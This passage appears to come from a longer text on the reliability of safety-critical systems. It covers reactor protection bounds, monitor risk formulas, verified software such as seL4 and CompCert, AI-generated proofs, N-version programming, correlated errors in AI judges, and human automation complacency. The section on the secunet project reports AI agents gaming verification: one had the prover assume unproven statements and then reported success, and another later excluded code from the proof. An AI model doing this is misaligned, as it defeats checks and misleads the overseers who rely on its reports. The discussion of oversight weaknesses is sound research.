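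After the licensing of Sizewell B, a UK government study group wrote in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998) that claims of very high reliability based on complete independence between software systems "are not believable".

### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by estimating something else about the simple system. Instead of judging how often it fails, assessors judge the chance that it has any design fault that could ever make it fail. Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that B is imperfect. The proof has three steps:

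1. The reactor is in danger only if A and B both fail on the same demand.

2. B can fail only if it is imperfect. The chance that both fail is therefore no more than the chance that A fails and B is imperfect.

3. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about B, the same on every demand. Knowing it gives no information about whether the next demand is one that A can't handle, so the chance of both is pA × pB.

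If pA is one in 1,000 and pB is one in 100, both systems fail together on at most one demand in 100,000. The two probabilities can be multiplied because B's imperfection, unlike difficulty, doesn't vary from demand to demand. The bound is also cautious because it assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does.

Any actual B either has a fault or doesn't, so Littlewood and Rushby interpret pB as the share of imperfect systems among all those that the same development process might have produced. The figure of one in 100,000 is thus an average over 99 systems in which B never fails and one in which B may be useless. A regulator who licenses a single reactor will probably get one of the 99, but if not, the reactor may fail on one demand in 1,000.

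The bound also applies only to demands that both systems are built to handle. In Hansard (1989), the record of the UK Parliament, a minister said that Sizewell B's primary system would protect against all faults. The secondary system would protect only against the "less unlikely" ones, so for the rarest faults the reactor would depend on the primary system's software alone.

Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for shared causes, such as a misunderstood safety requirement, which makes the bound roughly C + pA × pB. UK nuclear guidance recommends against claiming a value below 10⁻⁵ for such causes. With C at that limit, the total in the example is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both pA and pB to 10⁻⁴ would reduce their product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be just above 10⁻⁵.

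Sizewell B's own assessors reported a similar limit. In *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system*, Daly and Orme (1992) found that shared causes of failure, rather than random breakdowns, limited the reliability they could claim. Designers have still continued to claim very small probabilities of failure. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, cite a claim of 10⁻⁹ for the combined safety systems of a later design, the UK EPR. ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, listed justifying revised figures for that reactor's protection systems, separately and in combination, among the issues to resolve before construction.

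### The risk of a monitored system

A reactor has a safe state, but an aircraft's controller has to keep working. Littlewood and Rushby therefore adapt the argument to a controller that runs continuously and a simple monitor that raises an alarm when the controller violates a safety requirement. The risk per hour is at most

c1(M1 + FA × PB1) + c2(M2 + FB2 × PB2).

The first half of the formula covers misses and the second half covers false alarms. The values below are invented for illustration.

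| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| c1 | Cost of a miss | 1,000 |
| FA | Controller failures per hour, leaving out shared causes | 10⁻⁵ |
| PB1 | Probability that the monitor has a flaw that could cause misses | 10⁻³ |
| M1 | Misses per hour from shared causes, such as a sensor that both parts use | 10⁻⁷ |
| c2 | Cost of a false alarm | 10 or 1,000 |
| FB2 | False alarms per hour if the monitor has a flaw that could cause them | 10⁻³ |
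| PB2 | Probability that the monitor has such a flaw | 10⁻² |
| M2 | False alarms per hour from shared causes | 0 |

Without a monitor, the risk is 1,000 × 10⁻⁵, or about 0.01 per hour. With a monitor, misses occur at a rate of 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁸ per hour and add 0.00011 to the risk. False alarms occur at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. If each false alarm causes a loss of 10, they add 0.0001, and the total risk is 0.00021, about a fiftieth of the risk without a monitor. If each causes a loss of 1,000, they add 0.01. The total is then slightly above 0.01, so the system would be better without the monitor.

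In this example, the monitor is worth having as long as a false alarm costs less than about 989. A false alarm can cost that much when the correction is itself dangerous, such as shutting down an engine during take-off.

The shared cause M1 accounts for ten of every eleven misses, so removing it would reduce misses by 91%, compared with only 9% from proving the monitor perfect. An engineer with these numbers should give the monitor its own sensor before doing any more work on its software.

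A flaw that causes false alarms is more troublesome than one that causes misses. The monitor can miss something only when the controller fails, which happens once in 100,000 hours, but it can raise a false alarm at any time. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that 10⁻³ is good enough for PB1, whereas PB2 might have to be as low as 10⁻⁶ if false alarms have serious consequences. PB2 can be higher if testing shows that even a flawed monitor would raise few false alarms, which lowers FB2.

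The formula leaves out the risk that recovery fails, because it counts every failure the monitor catches as harmless. If a backup controller took over after each alarm and failed one time in 100, that would add 1,000 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.01, or 0.0001, to the risk, nearly as much as all the failures the monitor misses. Littlewood and Rushby leave recovery to future work.

Aircraft guidelines already suggest that a system can reach Level A, the highest level of assurance, with a Level C controller and a Level A monitor. This design still relies on correct rules, but it concentrates the most expensive work on the monitor, which is the smaller part.

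### Estimating the chance of perfection

The calculation is only as accurate as the estimate of pB, or of PB1 and PB2 for a monitor. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a simple channel supported by strong evidence, such as a formal proof and a clean test record. They admit, however, that the idea was new and they knew little about what values assessors would arrive at in practice. A single failure in the final tests also invalidates such an estimate, because it proves that the channel is imperfect, and the developers then have to replace the channel entirely.

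Clean test results give only limited support to the claim that a program is perfect, because a program that fails once in ten million demands will also pass a test of 100,000. Zhao and colleagues therefore replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", a probability of failure on demand no higher than some tiny number ε. In their example, a reactor makes two demands a year on its protection system for 50 years. An ε of 10⁻⁴ gives the system a 99% chance of handling all 100 demands, which is nearly as good as perfection for this reactor.

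If pB now stands for the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

ε(1 − pB) + pA × pB.

A quasi-perfect B adds at most ε to the chance of failure, and the earlier argument covers any other B. Setting ε to zero gives the original bound.

The bound depends heavily on ε. With pA at 10⁻³ and pB at 10⁻², an ε of 10⁻⁴ gives a bound of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, eleven times the bound for true perfection. An ε of 10⁻⁶ gives about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, only a tenth higher than the bound for true perfection.

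In return, long tests become useful evidence. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which ε is 10⁻⁶ and the assessor starts with little confidence in B. After ten million tests without a failure, the upper limit on the chance that B is not quasi-perfect falls from 78% to about 0.014%. In their earlier model, which required true perfection, the corresponding limit stays at 76%. But after 100,000 tests, the new limit is still 74%. The method seems to help only when the number of tests exceeds 1/ε, here a million. An assessor can calculate both bounds and use the better one, since both are conservative.

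### When doubts about both parts go together

The proof treats pA and pB as known numbers, but assessors have only beliefs about them, and these beliefs may be linked. If A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the assessor may suspect that B's developers misunderstood it too.

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that both teams understood the requirements. If they did, pA is 10⁻⁴ and pB is 10⁻³. If they didn't, both numbers are a hundred times higher. The average of pA is then about 0.0011 and the average of pB is about 0.011, and multiplying these averages gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. The correct method is to multiply pA by pB in each case and then take the weighted average of the products. This gives 10⁻⁴, about eight times as much, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% chance that both teams misunderstood the requirements.

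Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by making C large enough to allow for any such link. They think the link is weaker for a monitor that checks properties from the safety case, because the controller's developers work from a different document, the detailed requirements. That is plausible, but both documents could be based on the same misunderstanding of the plant.

Another method, from Littlewood and the statistician Andrey Povyakalo, requires no assumption about how the beliefs are related. Its rule is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that pB is below 10⁻⁴ can be 85% confident that the system's probability of failure is below 10⁻⁸.

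The remaining 15% can still account for most of the risk. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which the assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that pB, in the quasi-perfect sense, is below 10⁻². If the assessor can say nothing more, the average probability of failure could be as high as 5%, because the remaining doubt might cover systems that always fail. If the assessor is also certain that pA is below 10⁻³ and pB is below 0.1, the limit drops roughly ten-thousandfold, to about 5 × 10⁻⁶, even though the assessor's confidence in the stronger claims hasn't changed.

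A reviewer of the paper doubted that assessors who refuse to state a full set of beliefs would be more willing to state a few, given the legal consequences of a mistake. Zhao and colleagues replied that stating a few is still difficult but considerably simpler, and that an assessor who can't do so should decline to make a claim.

### A perfect monitor of the wrong property

None of these probabilities covers the possibility that the monitor checks the wrong property. On an Airbus A300 in 1997, a monitor that worked as specified classified data from a real stall as faulty and blanked the pilots' displays. Littlewood and Rushby considered widening "perfection" to include the choice of property, but decided against it. A property such as "the data look plausible" indicates the real danger well in some situations and badly in others. Its reliability therefore varies from case to case, but the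 proof needs something that is the same on every demand.

In the worked example, suppose the monitored property reveals 99% of the controller's dangerous failures. The other 1% adds 10⁻⁷ misses per hour, as many as the shared cause and ten times as many as flaws in the monitor. If the property reveals only 90%, the risk from misses rises tenfold, to about 0.0011. The designer could choose a more sensitive property, but it would probably raise more false alarms. A proof that the monitor's software meets its specification would lower PB1 but would not prevent any of these extra misses.

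## Software built with machine-checked proofs

A few programs come with a proof that they meet their specification on every possible input. They are the best examples of getting rules right in advance, and testers have since tried hard to find faults in several of them.

### What a proof establishes

A machine-checked proof starts from a specification in formal logic and a mathematical description of what each instruction in the programming language does. The author writes the proof in a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), which checks every step so that readers don't have to trust the author.

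Many of these proofs work by refinement. Suppose the specification of an operating system describes the programs waiting to run as a set, while the C code stores them in a linked list. The proof defines which lists represent which sets. It then shows that for any change an operation makes to the list, the specification allows a change to the set that keeps the two matching. So if they match at the start, they match after any number of operations.

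This conclusion depends on the compiler translating the code correctly and the hardware behaving as described. The specification also has to require the right behavior, which is the second of the two senses of "correct".

### seL4 and the cost of changing proven code

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that has full control of the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, reported what they believed was the first proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel meets its specification. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the proof covers 7,500 of the C lines and leaves out the code that starts the machine. The proof script is about 200,000 lines long.

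Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 9 went into general tools and libraries. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take about 6. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), a paper on an operating system built on seL4, puts the cost at $350 per line and describes that as too high for most systems. Klein and colleagues thought their costs compared well with those of high-level security certification, which by a rule of thumb costs $10,000 per line and gives far less assurance than a proof.

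Student projects and a port to another processor had revealed 16 defects in the C code before its proof began in earnest. The proof revealed another 144. Most were simple mistakes such as typos, but many could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole. An earlier stage, which compared the specification with a detailed design, led to about 500 changes in the two documents, about half of them related to bugs in the algorithms or design.

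Most of the effort went into more than 150 invariants, statements that must be true before and after every operation. For example, every back link in a linked list must point to the right entry. Code anywhere in the kernel could break an invariant, so each new one needs a proof for the whole kernel. This is why the cost of a change depends much more on what it touches than on its size:

| Change to seL4 | Work to update the proof |
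|---|---|
| Local optimisations that don't affect behaviour | Small, roughly in proportion to the change |
| A new call that combines existing ones, written in a day | Less than a person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces, which added 37% to the prototype's code | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Reply capabilities, less than 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

Reply capabilities are single-use permissions to answer a message. The kernel creates and deletes them as it runs, which broke many invariants about when it could safely create or delete a permission.

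Donaldson's *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) quotes a 1979 critique by DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis, who saw no reason why verifying a modified program should be easier than verifying the original. It was easier for seL4, where adding reply capabilities took 17% of the original proof effort. But that was still a person-year, which few developers could spend on such a small change.

*QED at Large* (2020), a survey, describes a study of seL4 which found that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the property being proved. At that rate, doubling the property's length would quadruple the length of the proof, and splitting the property into ten equal, independent parts would cut the total proof length to a tenth. This favours systems made of small modules with short specifications.

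The original proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe later proofs that the compiled binary matches the C code and that the kernel enforces its access rules. One program can sometimes learn another's secrets by measuring how long operations take. Researchers are still working on a proof that seL4 can prevent this, and a talk at the seL4 Summit 2026 reported progress.

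Klein and colleagues concede that their proof doesn't guarantee that the specification describes what users expect. But they argue that the specification is a third the size of the code, written in the same notation, and easier to reason about.

### Random tests of a proven compiler

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program requires. Donaldson divides its 42,000 lines of Coq into about 6,000 for the compiler, 4,000 for the language definitions and 32,000 for the proof. The work took about three person-years, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

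In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert along with mainstream compilers. Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs, and a test script compiles each one with several compilers and compares the outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong. This works only if each program has a single correct result, so Csmith has to avoid the 191 kinds of operation whose effect the C standard leaves undefined.

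Researchers testing compilers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs in three years. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC compiled a test of whether 1 is greater than 255 into code that returned true.

Yang and colleagues found that CompCert, like the other compilers they tested, produced wrong code, but the bugs were in parts that the proof didn't cover. They found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler, but not in CompCert's. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which they could find no wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time spent looking.

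The Csmith results are unusually good evidence that proof works, because the same random programs tested the proven and unproven parts of one compiler. But they cover only that compiler, and Csmith didn't generate programs with floating-point numbers, strings or recursion.

### Bugs in three verified distributed systems

Distributed systems keep copies of data on several computers and must keep them consistent even when messages arrive late, twice or not at all. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found in three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Fonseca and colleagues found the bugs by reading the code and exposing it to network and disk faults.

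| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The shim layer, unproven code that connects the proven program to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi's server assumed that one read would return a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part had arrived |
| The verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's tools could accept an incorrect program when they ran with incompatible libraries |
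| The specification | 2 | IronFleet's didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once |
| The proven protocols | 0 | |

One of Chapar's bugs occurred even though its proof was correct. As with Doyle's fragile controllers, the proof relied on a model that did not match the real system. The algorithm depended on a reliable network, but the servers sent updates by a method that can duplicate messages. When an old update arrived a second time, the server applied it again and overwrote newer data. A user could then see the reply to a message but not the message itself.

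The buggy components typically had only a few hundred lines of code. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing kit for these components that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

The researchers spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for protocol bugs. They found none, which is impressive because they found many in mature unverified systems. But in the mailing-list post *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objected that this was the wrong comparison. The useful question is which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources, which the study didn't measure.

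### What AI has done to the cost of proofs

AI models are well suited to writing proofs because a wrong proof wastes time but doesn't get past the checker. Donaldson, who had largely switched from proofs to random testing because proofs didn't scale, considers the models of late 2025 a sudden, large improvement.

In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 prove one stage of a compiler correct. The proof was about 7,800 lines long and took about 96 hours. Claude used a 5,300-line proof for a closely related stage as its template. Human experts had spent several months on that earlier proof. One of the people involved had tried to write the new proof by hand and given up.

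Other tests asked AI to prove statements that experts had already worked out, so they didn't test whether AI could find the right statements. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) reports that an agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs. For *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to run on local machines, and it proved 52% of 660 seL4 theorems. The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* proved up to 78% on a different seL4 benchmark.

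*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (De Moura, 2026) describes a more complete project, in which AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original. The conversion took about a week and the proof is about 32,000 lines long, according to a talk summary from AI Engineer (2026). The theorem covers only data smaller than a gigabyte, a limit that comes from the AI's method of proof. It would also be true of a compressor that left its input unchanged, so the project still needed zlib's ordinary tests.

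Gopinathan (2026), in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, removed the proofs and documentation from a Lean library and had an AI agent attack it. In 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program relies on. The agent also found that a 156-byte file that vastly overstated the size of its contents could crash the archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about.

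*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) gives the clearest figures on the effort required. At the German security company secunet, AI agents wrote nearly all of a 77,700-line collection of security software, and an automatic prover confirmed 49,280 conditions about it. For FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme, a person supervised the agents for about six hours, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for comparable work. Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less effort than verifying by hand, but the estimate rests on this single comparison. For most modules, the proof shows only that the program won't fail with errors such as overflow, not that it computes the right result.

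Some serious bugs passed every proof. In a program for secure remote login (SSH), the agent swapped two fields in the formula for the encryption keys. The initial exchange with another program, OpenSSH, seemed to work, but the first encrypted message failed. The agents also cheated. One told the prover to assume statements it couldn't prove, and then reported success. After a human reviewer caught this and Philipp banned it, the agent excluded code from the proof in many places. The project therefore relied on a monitor as well as on correct rules.

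### Whether cheaper proofs favour correct rules

Correct rules become more attractive when proofs take less work, provided somebody can write the specification. For seL4, the specification took about four person-months, or about 2.5% of the work, while the kernel took 2.2 person-years and the proof specific to it took 11. If AI cut the proof work by a factor of 20, the total would fall from about 13.5 person-years to 3, and the specification's share would rise to 11%. This is only an illustration, because Philipp's figures come from a weaker kind of proof. It also leaves out the time people would spend checking the specification.

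De Moura argues that specifications are easier to write than fast programs, because a slow program that is obviously correct can serve as the specification for a fast one. This works for compression or sorting, but nobody has a slow, obviously correct program for driving a car, and specifying a safe objective may require far more information.

De Moura also argues that attempting a proof exposes wrong assumptions. That happened with seL4, where it led to hundreds of changes, but not with the SSH keys. A failed proof reveals a conflict between formal statements. The published standard gave the correct order of the fields, but the formal specification omitted it, so the prover had nothing to compare the code with.

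AI may have a larger effect on maintenance, which Tweag (2026) calls one of the biggest burdens of formal proofs. Donaldson cites growing evidence that AI can repair proofs after a program changes. If updating the proofs for a change like seL4's reply capabilities took days rather than a year, developers could keep proofs for software that changes often. This would reduce one advantage of monitoring, that engineers can change the controller without repeating a proof.

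Proofs that take less work also help monitors, since a monitor and its backup controller are small enough to be natural candidates for proof. Engineers already use seL4 to support monitoring. At the seL4 Summit 2026, the company Kry10 described using the kernel's isolation to keep faults in other software from affecting safety functions, such as stopping a machine when a person gets too close. Another project generates run-time monitors for systems built on seL4.

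The successes so far are mostly small or stable components that people chose partly because they could specify them. De Moura notes that zlib follows a clear published standard and is simpler than a database. These successes are strong evidence that proof removes faults from the code it covers, but they can't show how often people could write an adequate specification for something like an automated car.

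Donaldson's new project, Keystone, will test proofs on a larger system, the software that runs language models for their users. This software is attractive partly because its specification is unusually clean. It should compute a particular mathematical function of the model's weights and the preceding text. A proof could establish that the software computes this function correctly, but not that the model's answers are true or safe.

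## Experiments on whether monitors catch errors

A proof can show that a monitor's software meets its specification, but not how often the monitor catches the controller's errors. Researchers have measured this by giving monitors errors to find and counting the misses. The monitors were either programs that checked other programs or people watching machines.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

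Engineers can check a program by having a second team write its own version from the same specification and comparing the outputs. With three or more versions, the system can use the majority's answer. They call this method N-version programming. In the early 1980s, its supporters hoped that programs written separately would fail independently, which would make joint failures extremely rare.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program takes a set of radar points, checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides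 whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor.

Every program first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* gives 127 as the expected number if failures were independent. The standard deviation is about 11, so the actual number was about 100 standard deviations too high. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

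Some pairs of programs failed together much more often than others. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from California, failed on all of them. Program 20 failed on only 936 inputs in total, so if the two programs had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same input.

The published counts also show how well one program could have monitored another. On average, a program failed on 702 inputs, and a pair of programs failed together on 13. If one randomly chosen program had been the controller and another its monitor, comparing their outputs would have caught about 98% of the controller's failures. It would also have raised about as many false alarms, on inputs where only the monitor was wrong. But if program 20 had monitored program 8, the comparison might have caught none of program 8's failures.

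Majority voting among three programs helped far less than independence would predict, but it still helped a lot:

| Arrangement | Average failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| One program | 702 |
| Majority of three, observed | 37 |
| Majority of three, if failures were independent | About 1 |

One bad program caused half the failures, so a different group of students could have produced quite different averages. Van der Meulen's doctoral thesis on this kind of software cites a later analysis by Knight and Leveson that put the gain from voting at 20 to 50 times.

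### The dispute over the result

The computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

The critics said their own experiments at UCLA had given different results. In one, the team found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 it removed before accepting the programs. Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA team had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures were independent. The number of identical faults is only loosely related to how often programs fail together. In the 1986 experiment, four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer when the arithmetic has limited precision.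 This shared fault made more than one program fail at the same time on only eight inputs. Other programs failed together because of faults that looked unrelated. In a later experiment with 20 programs, a NASA-led team that included one of the critics did test for independence and also rejected it.

Another complaint was that students working casually, with only 200 acceptance tests, had produced poor programs. Knight and Leveson pointed out that the average failure rate was 0.07%, against 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, though the inputs there may have been harder. They also cited a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. A person who writes tests may well overlook the same cases as the people who write the programs. Professional experience didn't obviously help either. A participant with more than ten years of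 it and a student with none wrote programs with faults that caused failures on the same inputs.

The critics also argued that a six-page specification left little room for programs to differ, whereas UCLA's ran to 64 pages. Knight and Leveson answered that UCLA's was long because it prescribed the algorithms, which made the programs more alike.

Whether it counts as a failure when the programs disagree depends on what they control. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected that if two out of three programs give different wrong answers, there is no majority, so the system doesn't output a wrong answer. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has still failed. Joseph's point is reasonable when the controlled system has a safe state. For example, Swedish railways ran two separately written programs for signalling near Gothenburg and turned the signals red whenever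 the programs disagreed. But Knight and Leveson are right about a flight controller, which has to keep producing commands.

Knight and Leveson raised the strongest objection themselves. They had tested only one problem, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and said the result might not extend to other problems. They concluded only that designers shouldn't calculate reliability by assuming that programs fail independently, and didn't claim that voting was useless.

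Evidence from larger commercial programs is more encouraging. Van der Meulen describes Ilir Gashi's study of bug reports for four database products. Very few of the bugs affected more than one product, and none caused failures in more than two. But bug reports include only failures that somebody noticed, and people are least likely to notice a wrong answer when every product gives it.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

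Programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why with a function that gives the difficulty of each input. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer writes a program that fails on input x. Two programs written separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

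(mean of θ)² + (variance of θ).

If failures were independent, the joint failure rate would equal the squared mean alone, without the variance term. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. In the 1986 experiment, the squared mean was about half a joint failure per million inputs, but the average pair had 13, so variation in difficulty accounts for nearly all the joint failures.

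In the model, voting also makes failure more likely on some inputs. A majority of three fails with probability 3θ² − 2θ³, which is lower than θ when θ is below a half and higher when θ is above a half. If 60% of programmers would get an input wrong, a majority of three gets it wrong 65% of the time. Eckhardt and Lee therefore gave a condition for when several versions are better than one.

The covariance in the earlier calculation for Sizewell B becomes a variance here, because both programs come from the same population of programmers. A variance can't be negative, so in this model the programs can at best fail independently. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended the model to programs built by different methods. These could in principle fail together less often than independent programs would, if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other.

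*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a possible trade-off in which testing makes each program more reliable but also makes the programs more alike. If testers run two programs on the same inputs and fix whatever fails, the faults left in both are the ones those inputs don't reveal.

### Checks written into a program

A monitor can test whether the results have properties that any correct answer must have, instead of recomputing the whole answer. For instance, the specification for the interceptor program calls for a symmetric 15-by-15 matrix, so a check could compare each entry with its mirror image. This takes far less code than recomputing the matrix, but it would pass a matrix that was symmetric but wrong.

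In *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection* (1990), Leveson, Cha and colleagues tested self-checks on programs from the 1986 experiment. Each of 24 programmers wrote checks from the specification alone, then studied an existing program and added checks to its code. The team ran the modified programs and compared how well the checks and voting detected errors.

The programmers differed greatly in their ability to write useful checks. Some checks would have caught an error if the programmers had put them elsewhere in the program, and many raised false alarms. Combining checks based on the specification with checks based on the code worked better than using specification-based checks alone. A programmer who has read the code knows which intermediate values it produces and can test them.

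The checks also found faults that a comparison of 28 programs over a million inputs had missed. Voting compares only the final outputs, whereas a check inside a program can detect a wrong intermediate value even if the output is right or every version gives the same wrong output. Voting is hard to extend to intermediate values, because the programs would all have to produce the same ones and so would have to work in much the same way.

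Adding checks to a program doesn't necessarily make it safer. The risk formula for monitored systems showed that false alarms can do more harm than misses, and this experiment produced many false alarms. The participants were also adding code to programs they hadn't written, so they could introduce new mistakes. The results support having several people write checks, since one person's checks may be much more useful than another's and nobody can be sure in advance whose will be better.

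### AI models that make the same mistakes

Writing dozens of versions of a program used to be too expensive for most projects, but AI coding agents can now do it in hours. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with the original specification. They had 23 models, run with five agent systems, each write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

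Of these 48 programs, 27 then made no errors on a million inputs. The other 21 often failed on the same inputs. There were 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

Most of the joint failures came from one geometry mistake. Two of the conditions depend on the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which is much too large if the triangle is long and flat. Changing the programming language didn't prevent this. Of the 146 pairs in which the programs were in different languages and both had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Using different agent systems didn't reliably prevent it either.

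Voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful with coding agents. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one program that failed on 10,469 inputs. The other 47 programs averaged only about 173 failures. The worst group of three still failed on 419 inputs, because voting can't help if two of the three share a mistake. Every program from OpenAI's Codex that passed the acceptance tests made no errors afterwards, so choosing Codex would have worked better than voting, but a designer without a reference program wouldn't have known to choose it.

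Correlated errors matter even more when one model judges another, because a judge that makes the same mistake will approve it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options, two models that chose wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they differed in both company and architecture.

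Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own. They also found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models became more capable. The effect that Eckhardt and Lee described could explain part of this, since better models fail less often on easy questions and their remaining failures are on questions that are hard for all of them. Shared training data is another likely cause.

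AI judges can still be useful despite these results, since even correlated programs caught most of each other's errors in the 1986 experiment. But a judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its value as a monitor, which depends on its accuracy on the cases that the monitored model gets wrong. Developers have to measure that accuracy separately.

### People watching machines

Many designers give the last check to a person, whose mistakes should at least differ from a computer's. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that this often leaves people with a job they can't do. Designers automate a task because they consider the operator unreliable, and then ask the same operator to watch the automation and take over if it fails.

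Bainbridge gave several reasons why having operators monitor an automated system works badly. Research on attention had shown that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Operators who seldom control the plant by hand lose the skill, yet they have to take over when something unusual happens, which takes more skill than normal. If the computer decides faster than a person can, or weighs more information, the operator can't check its decisions in time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

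Good feedback control makes gradual faults even harder to notice, because a controller that holds the output steady hides them until it can no longer compensate. In the hot-water tank, an integrator would keep the temperature right while the heating element slowly failed, so a person watching only the thermometer would see nothing wrong until the element reached full power and the water began to cool.

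Bainbridge reasoned from industrial experience and earlier research, and did not report an experiment. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported one in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Participants did three tasks at once on a computer, as a pilot might. They followed a moving target with a joystick, kept fuel tanks at the right levels, and watched engine gauges for malfunctions. An automatic routine dealt with most of the malfunctions, and the participants had to catch the ones it missed.

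For some participants, the routine handled a constant share of the malfunctions, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For the others, the share switched between these two levels every ten minutes.

| Reliability of the routine | Share of its failures that people caught |
|---|---|
| Constant | 33% |
| Varying | 82% |

Participants whose automated routine kept the same reliability apparently came to trust it and gave their attention to the other tasks. In a second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch and the problem disappeared, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the misses. When people have three tasks and limited attention, it is sensible to give less of it to the task a machine is already doing, but they then miss the machine's failures.

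Making a controller more consistent reduces the number of errors, but it may also reduce the share that a human monitor catches. If a controller failed half as often but the operator missed 67% of the failures instead of 18%, more failures would get through than before.

More recent evidence supports Bainbridge's prediction about lost skills. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so some of the difference may have other causes, such as a change in the mix of patients.

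### People reviewing what AI decides

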